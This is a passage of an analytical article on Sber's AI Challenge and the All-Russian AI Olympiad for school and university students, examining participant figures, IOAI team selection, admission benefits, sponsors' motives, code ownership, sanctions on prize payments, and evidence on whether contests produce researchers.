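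The share is probably higher now that people can enter alone. If each individual or team in 2026 uploaded nine solutions on average, as in 2023, the 44,000 solutions came from about 4,900 entries. The true number could easily be half or twice that, since nobody has published how the uploads were spread. It is also unclear whether answers to the short qualifying problems count as solutions. AI Alliance Russia said the 2025 total covered "all stages", so it may include them. If so, an average of three per participant would be very low, and a large proportion of participants can't have done much after signing up.

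Two counts for the 2026 All-Russian AI Olympiad differ widely. The contest held its awards on 20 November, about a week before AI Challenge did. The Ministry of Education reported a record 69,000 applications from 63 countries, according to Агентство «Москва». The Moscow education department, quoted in another report by the agency, put the number of participants at more than 36,000, from Russia and 47 other countries.

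Both can be right. About half of those who applied may never have attempted a problem, and some may have applied twice. But officials easily slip from one number to the other. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told the winners that 60 out of almost 70,000 children had reached the final, fewer than one in a thousand. With 69,000 applicants the figure is one in 1,150. With 36,000 participants it is one in 600, and his comparison no longer holds. (The two bodies don't even agree on the final itself. The ministry counted 60 finalists, 14 of them from Moscow, and the Moscow department 61, with 15 from Moscow.)

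If the same proportion of AI Challenge registrants took part in earnest, there were about

16,000 × 36,000 / 69,000 ≈ 8,300

of them in 2026. An entrant's chance of winning would be nearly twice as high as the headline figure implies. The growth since 2025 would still be 60%, provided that Sber counted in the same way in both years and that the proportion of idle registrations stayed the same. Neither is certain. If the 10,000 of 2025 had all uploaded something and the 16,000 of 2026 had merely registered, the contest might not have grown at all. Against this, the number of solutions went up by almost half, and it is hard to see how that could happen without more people doing the work.

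### Where the figures come from

No newspaper says it checked the organisers' figures. The АПИ-Урал article and Кравченко's both end with a label marking them as Sberbank advertising and the registration code that Russian law requires for online advertisements. The national weekly *Аргументы и факты* ran Девятова's report on the awards in its company news section, and Учительская газета illustrated its report with a photograph from Sber's press service. ITMO interviewed its students itself, but it was an academic partner of the 2024 contest and had little reason to question the totals.

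Outlets abroad mostly reworked the same texts. JBKlutse's version of the 2024 launch announcement has "more than 36 thousand children", while IT News Africa's has "a staggering 36,000". After that year's awards, The Hans India reported that "young children and professionals" had taken part, although the contest was closed to adults. The mistake probably came from a quotation in the press release about training "talented young professionals".

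The names, ages and places of individual winners are more reliable than the totals. A school or a parent would notice if a newspaper invented a prize, but hardly anyone outside Sber could check whether there were 16,000 registrations or 12,000. Sber should be able to give a detailed breakdown, because students register and upload their work on the contest's own website. It also appears to track its advertising by country. MENews247's *Real-world cases, high competition, and young AI talent* (2026) reprinted the 2026 launch announcement, and its link to the contest website includes a tag for India, of the kind marketers use to count the visitors each advertisement brings.

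## What do the winners and the organisers gain?

Besides prize money, the organisers offer AI Challenge winners a chance to prepare for IOAI, the AI olympiad for school students, but accounts of this offer differ. In the launch announcement, AI Alliance Russia promised a place in a training programme for the 2027 Russian team. After the awards, АПИ-Урал reported that winners would be able to go through selection for the team. Neither version promises a place on the team. The difference matters because training is useful to everyone who attends, while a student can be eliminated from selection after one bad day. Both versions may describe the same event, since the AI Alliance chose its 2026 team at a camp that was both a course and a competition.

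### The way into the Russian team

The Alliance and Central University ran the selection for 2026 as a contest called Northern Eurasia OAI. According to AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026), 164 candidates from 17 countries took part in the preliminary rounds, and 60 students from 23 Russian cities went on to a camp at SberUniversity, Sberbank's training campus. There they solved 12 problems, spent more than 30 hours in competition rounds and attended 13 lectures by speakers from universities and companies such as Sberbank, VK and Kaspersky Lab. The organisers then named a team of eight.

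After two more months of training, the team won seven gold medals and one bronze in Kazakhstan in August 2026. It finished ahead of China and Poland in a field of about 465 students from 105 countries. Artem Gorokhov, a tenth-grader from St Petersburg, was the overall winner. Kirill Labzin, another gold medallist, said he had fulfilled a dream after a fairly long selection process, according to Вести's *Российские школьники поделились впечатлениями от победы на олимпиаде по ИИ* (2026).

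AI Alliance Russia writes that the medallists included winners of AI Challenge, the All-Russian AI Olympiad and other contests, but does not say who won which. None of the eight is among the AI Challenge winners named by ITMO and the regional press, but those are only a fraction of all winners, so the Alliance may well be right. Even then, we could infer little about how much AI Challenge contributed to their success, since strong students enter many contests and these eight also had months of coaching from Central University.

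The team will have room for newcomers in 2027, since six of its eight members were in the eleventh grade, the last year of Russian school. Only Gorokhov and Nikita Pudovkin can return. The next IOAI contest will take place in Singapore on 4–10 July, according to IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, about four weeks earlier in the year than the last one. If the Alliance leaves as much time between naming the team and the olympiad as it did in 2026, it will have to choose the team by mid-April.

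AI Challenge is only partial preparation for IOAI. Its entrants can spend weeks on a single task, while at IOAI in 2026 each student had six hours for three problems. The problems on one day covered audio, the control of simulated robots and a word search based on meaning. On the other day, students had to fool an image-recognition model with small changes to its input, detect text written by language models, and generate versions of the olympiad's logo. IOAI's organisers want problems that off-the-shelf methods can't easily solve, and for 2027 they ask that a solution run in under ten minutes on one fairly modest graphics processor. A student who won AI Challenge by combining six large models would need a different approach at IOAI.

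One stage of the 2027 format does suit AI Challenge entrants better. Students first work on three problems at home for a month, and the first of the two contests in Singapore continues those problems. The work at home doesn't count towards the result, but someone used to improving one solution for weeks should be well prepared for that contest.

### University places

A Russian school student whose priority is university admission has a good reason to prefer the All-Russian AI Olympiad. Its winners and prize-winners in 2026 receive 100 points, the maximum, for the state school-leaving exam in informatics, according to Агентство «Москва». Russian universities admit most students on the sum of their scores in several such exams, usually three. Universities generally require an olympiad winner to score at least 75 in the exam itself before they grant the full mark. The full mark adds 25 points,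 out of a possible 300, for a student who scores 75, but only two points for a student who scores 98.

The benefit has been larger in some years. www1.ru's *Winners of the All-Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence will have a chance* (2024) reported that winners and prize-winners would receive extra points or could enter leading universities without entrance exams. The benefit depends on the university and the degree course.

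| | AI Challenge 2026 | All-Russian AI Olympiad 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | school and university students up to 25 | school students in grades 8–11 and college students |
| Final | two weeks of work on one company task, alone or in a team | two individual rounds of six hours each |
| Main rewards | money, and training or selection for the IOAI team | 100 points for the state informatics exam |

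The organisers of AI Challenge announced no admission benefit for 2026. Diniyar Murtashin won his AI Challenge category in 2025, but ITMO reports that he entered the university through another contest, the National Technological Competition, in which he had competed in big data and machine learning. Students can enter several contests, as Pudovkin did when he won IOAI gold in August and was a prize-winner at the All-Russian AI Olympiad in November.

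### Winners who cannot join the team

Much of this is no use to winners from abroad. IOAI is a contest between national teams, so a student from India would normally have to qualify for the Indian team. In an announcement for readers abroad, published by MENews247, the organisers made the same offer of training for the Russian team without explaining whether foreigners could accept it. Foreign students could enter the preliminary rounds of the 2026 selection online, but all 60 students at the camp came from Russian cities.

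The All-Russian AI Olympiad has been international since 2025. In *Registration for Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2025 Now Open*, HSE University promised winners benefits when they apply to Russian universities. The olympiad's 2026 finalists included students from Kazakhstan, Armenia, Belarus and Cyprus, for whom these benefits have value only if they want to study in Russia.

University Students of any nationality are too old for IOAI and have already been admitted to university. But Egor Kulakov, the eighth-grader among the 2026 winners, could try for the IOAI team four years in a row.

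Apart from the money, everyone gains experience. Fyodor Stepin, a Beginner in 2025, said he used to be able to present his work only from a user's point of view and had learned to explain it technically. Alexander Smirnov, who won Sber AI's task that year, told ITMO that he had discovered the processing of engineering models, a field he might go on studying. Kulakov said meeting other entrants gave him ideas for new projects. Ivan Kiselev, who already has a job in the field, told В городе N that he competes for variety and because he enjoys it.

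These benefits are believable, and some may matter more in the long run than the prize money. But the organisers and a university proud of its students chose whom to quote, and their press releases would not include a 14-year-old who failed the qualifying round and lost interest in programming.

### What Sber says it wants

At the launch of AI Challenge, Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin called it "a springboard to the future" for the entrants and for Russia. He said that work on real business problems gave students the skills they would need at leading technology companies. At the awards he said he had no doubt that the entrants included future start-up founders and leading AI researchers, and was confident that they would contribute to the technological development of "our country". That is an odd hope when 7,000 of the 16,000 participants live outside Russia, unless Sber expects some of them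 to move there or work for Russian companies.

Valeria Vorobyova, the Alliance's chief executive, was more direct about the business interest when she congratulated the IOAI team. She wants top specialists to emerge "predictably and in sufficient numbers", so that companies can rely on them. The team's selection camp fits this aim because several of its lecturers came from companies that might later want to hire the students.

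Sber recruits openly from another contest. The four members of Russia's team at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest held in Tashkent, won two gold and two silver medals. A Sberbank team met them at the airport with presents, and the bank invited them to work for it, according to CNews' *Школьников, победивших на международной олимпиаде по информатике IOI, позвали работать в Сбербанк* (2026). The medallists too had trained partly at SberUniversity.

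The reports on the 2026 AI Challenge awards contain no such invitation. In the only known case of the organisers giving winners work, two earlier winners helped to write the 2024 investment task, according to Dagestan's education ministry. Sber very likely also approaches strong entrants privately, because over the five-month contest it learns much more than it would in a job interview about how they write code, how long they persist and how well they answer experts' questions.

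Another likely benefit is publicity, because a yearly contest with a ceremony at Sber's own conference associates the bank with AI and with gifted children. The bank evidently values this enough to pay for advertisements about the contest. In the rules of a different contest, a blockchain hackathon, Sberbank listed its aims as drawing developers to its own blockchain platform, demonstrating the platform, gaining partners and clients, and increasing the number of products built on it. AI Challenge does not tie entrants to one Sber product in this way, and children are not an obvious market for corporate software.

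### The place of the state

The Russian government has similar aims. When the IOAI team won, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that such medallists would drive technology forward. He promised support through "Youth and Children" and "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State", two of the large state spending programmes known as national projects. On the same occasion, Stanislav Bliznyuk, the head of T-Bank, spoke of strengthening Russia's "technological sovereignty", which usually means reducing its dependence on foreign technology.

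The contest was linked to national ambition before the current projects began. When it started in 2021, Computer Weekly quoted one of its backers as hoping that cooperation between government, researchers and business would soon place Russia among the world leaders in AI.

The state is less directly involved in AI Challenge than in the All-Russian AI Olympiad, which was part of the national "Digital Economy" programme in 2024 and whose winners receive a benefit that only the state can authorise. AI Challenge belongs to a bank and an association of companies, and it pays its winners in cash. The state controls the bank, so the difference is smaller than it looks. However, Chernyshenko's promise concerned the olympiad team, and there is no sign that it included money for AI Challenge.

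### What the companies receive, and who owns it

A company that sets a task gets many attempts at one of its problems. In 2026 entrants uploaded 44,000 solutions, an average of 4,400 per task, and the prize fund averaged 1.56 million rubles (about 14,000 dollars) per task. The company's full cost is higher because it also has to prepare data and find experts. Most solutions will be poor or nearly identical, but the leaderboard shows which approaches work on the company's own data, and entrants may notice something its employees have missed. The best-documented example is Egor Pokroev's discovery of a leak in VK's data. Vedyakhin says that students' solutions sometimes surprise even experienced experts from the largest technology companies.

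The reports on the awards do not name any company that has put a student's program into service. Finalists have to build product prototypes, which usually need a good deal of work before customers can use them.

The organisers do not say in their announcements who owns the solutions, though the contest's full rules should make this clear. If they don't, the copyright in a program belongs to the student who wrote it, because Russian law protects programs in the same way as literary works. Under Article 1060 of the Civil Code, the organiser of a public contest for such works has the first claim to a contract to use a winning one and must pay the author for that use. The contest's conditions can change this, and companies that run contests often ask entrants to transfer their rights or grant a free licence.

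If AI Challenge left the default in place and a student's program won VK's task, VK would have to agree a fee with the student before running it on its network. The prize would not count as the fee, because the student earned it by winning. A program that won nothing would stay with its author, and VK would not even have first claim to it.

Ownership of the code may matter less than it seems, because copyright covers a program's text, not the method behind it. VK's developers could read the winning entry, learn which columns of the data were useful and write their own version. They could also fix a data leak without anyone's permission. The organisers reran programs in 2025, so they must have received copies of the finalists' code. A student may also have no copyright to sell in code that an AI agent wrote with little human direction, because Russian law recognises only people as authors.

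### Sanctions, prizes and travel

Sberbank came under heavy Western sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States and the United Kingdom froze its assets in April 2022. In June, the European Union removed it from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and in July it froze the bank's assets.

The EU has since extended its measures to much of the rest of Russian banking, as the EEAS, its diplomatic service, reported in *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks*. On 16 November 2026, less than two weeks before the awards, it imposed sanctions on 12 people and 101 organisations in banking, finance and energy, as the Council of the EU announced in *Ukraine* (2026). According to Ведомости's *Евросоюз включил более 40 российских банков в санкционный список* (2026), the organisations include 49 banks and YooMoney, an electronic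 payment service that Sberbank has fully owned since 2020.

For a winner in Germany, this would make an ordinary transfer from Sberbank practically impossible, and the November measures rule out most of the other Russian banks that could have sent the money. American rules are stricter in that they forbid people in the United States not only to send money to a blocked bank but also to receive money from one, unless the Treasury gives permission. A winner in Kazakhstan or India is not bound by these rules, but banks in such countries have often refused payments from sanctioned Russian banks for fear of American penalties.

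It is unknown how far this has affected AI Challenge. No press report describes a foreign winner who failed to receive a prize. The organisers do not discuss sanctions in their announcements, and they do not explain how they pay winners abroad or which organisation sends the money. Astana Hub's *The international Artificial Intelligence Competition for Children and Youth*, the call to entrants in Kazakhstan, gives the prize fund in dollars but adds "in ruble equivalent". This suggests that winners are paid in rubles. A foreign winner could receive rubles in a Russian account but might then struggle to take the money home. A Canadian was among the winners in 2024, so this problem could already have arisen.

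Sanctions on a bank do not stop a student from flying to Moscow, but the fare could be a bigger obstacle for a family in Ethiopia. The organisers' announcements do not cover visas or who pays the fare. Kulakov did not say whether he met the Indian and Dutch entrants in Moscow or online.

### Do contests produce researchers?

Vedyakhin is almost certainly right to predict that the entrants include future researchers, since 16,000 young people chose to sign up for an AI contest and some of them will go into research. They might well have done so without AI Challenge, and it is much harder to determine whether the contest makes anyone more likely to become a researcher.

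The best evidence comes from mathematics. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. They compared each person's score, out of 42, with their later doctorates, publications and citations. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations.

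So a hard contest can identify future researchers, because scores on a few hours of problems at age 17 help predict the next 20 years of research. Success in the contest may not have helped these researchers, since the same ability could have produced both their scores and their papers.

Agarwal and Gaule could test part of this because olympiad medals depend on cut-offs. If bronze requires 15 points, a student with 15 and one with 14 are almost equally able, and the difference may come down to one marker's view of one proof, but only the first gets a medal. If medals themselves created opportunities or gave people confidence, students just above the cut-off should have noticeably better careers than those just below it. Agarwal and Gaule found no such difference. The medal appears to have reflected talent without adding much to the person's later output.

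The comparison doesn't measure the effect of taking part, since even the student with 14 points had trained for years and travelled to the olympiad. That experience may have drawn some contestants into mathematics. Unlike the mathematical olympiad, AI Challenge pays money, admits anyone who registers, and leads towards companies where much of the work never appears in a journal, so a count of papers would miss many successful careers.

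Sber could run a similar test. It has the leaderboard scores of everyone who uploaded a solution, including those who just missed a prize, and could ask both groups in ten years what they are doing. A single contest would be far too small. Suppose 60% of the 16 individual winners go into AI research, compared with 50% of the 16 people ranked just below them. The standard error of the difference is

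√(0.6 × 0.4 / 16 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 16) ≈ 17.5 percentage points,

so a gap of ten points could easily be luck. With ten years of contests and 160 people in each group, the standard error would fall to about 5.5 points. Even then, a true effect of that size would only sometimes stand out from chance.

Agarwal and Gaule also found that Olympiad competitors from low-income countries went on to publish 34% less than competitors from rich countries with the same scores. Since both groups had shown the same talent at 17, the most likely explanation is what happened to them afterwards, such as whether they could study at a strong university. Further help may therefore make an unusually large difference to a gifted 15-year-old from Bangladesh or Ethiopia among the contest's 7,000 participants from abroad. The further help that AI Challenge advertises is training for the Russian national team.
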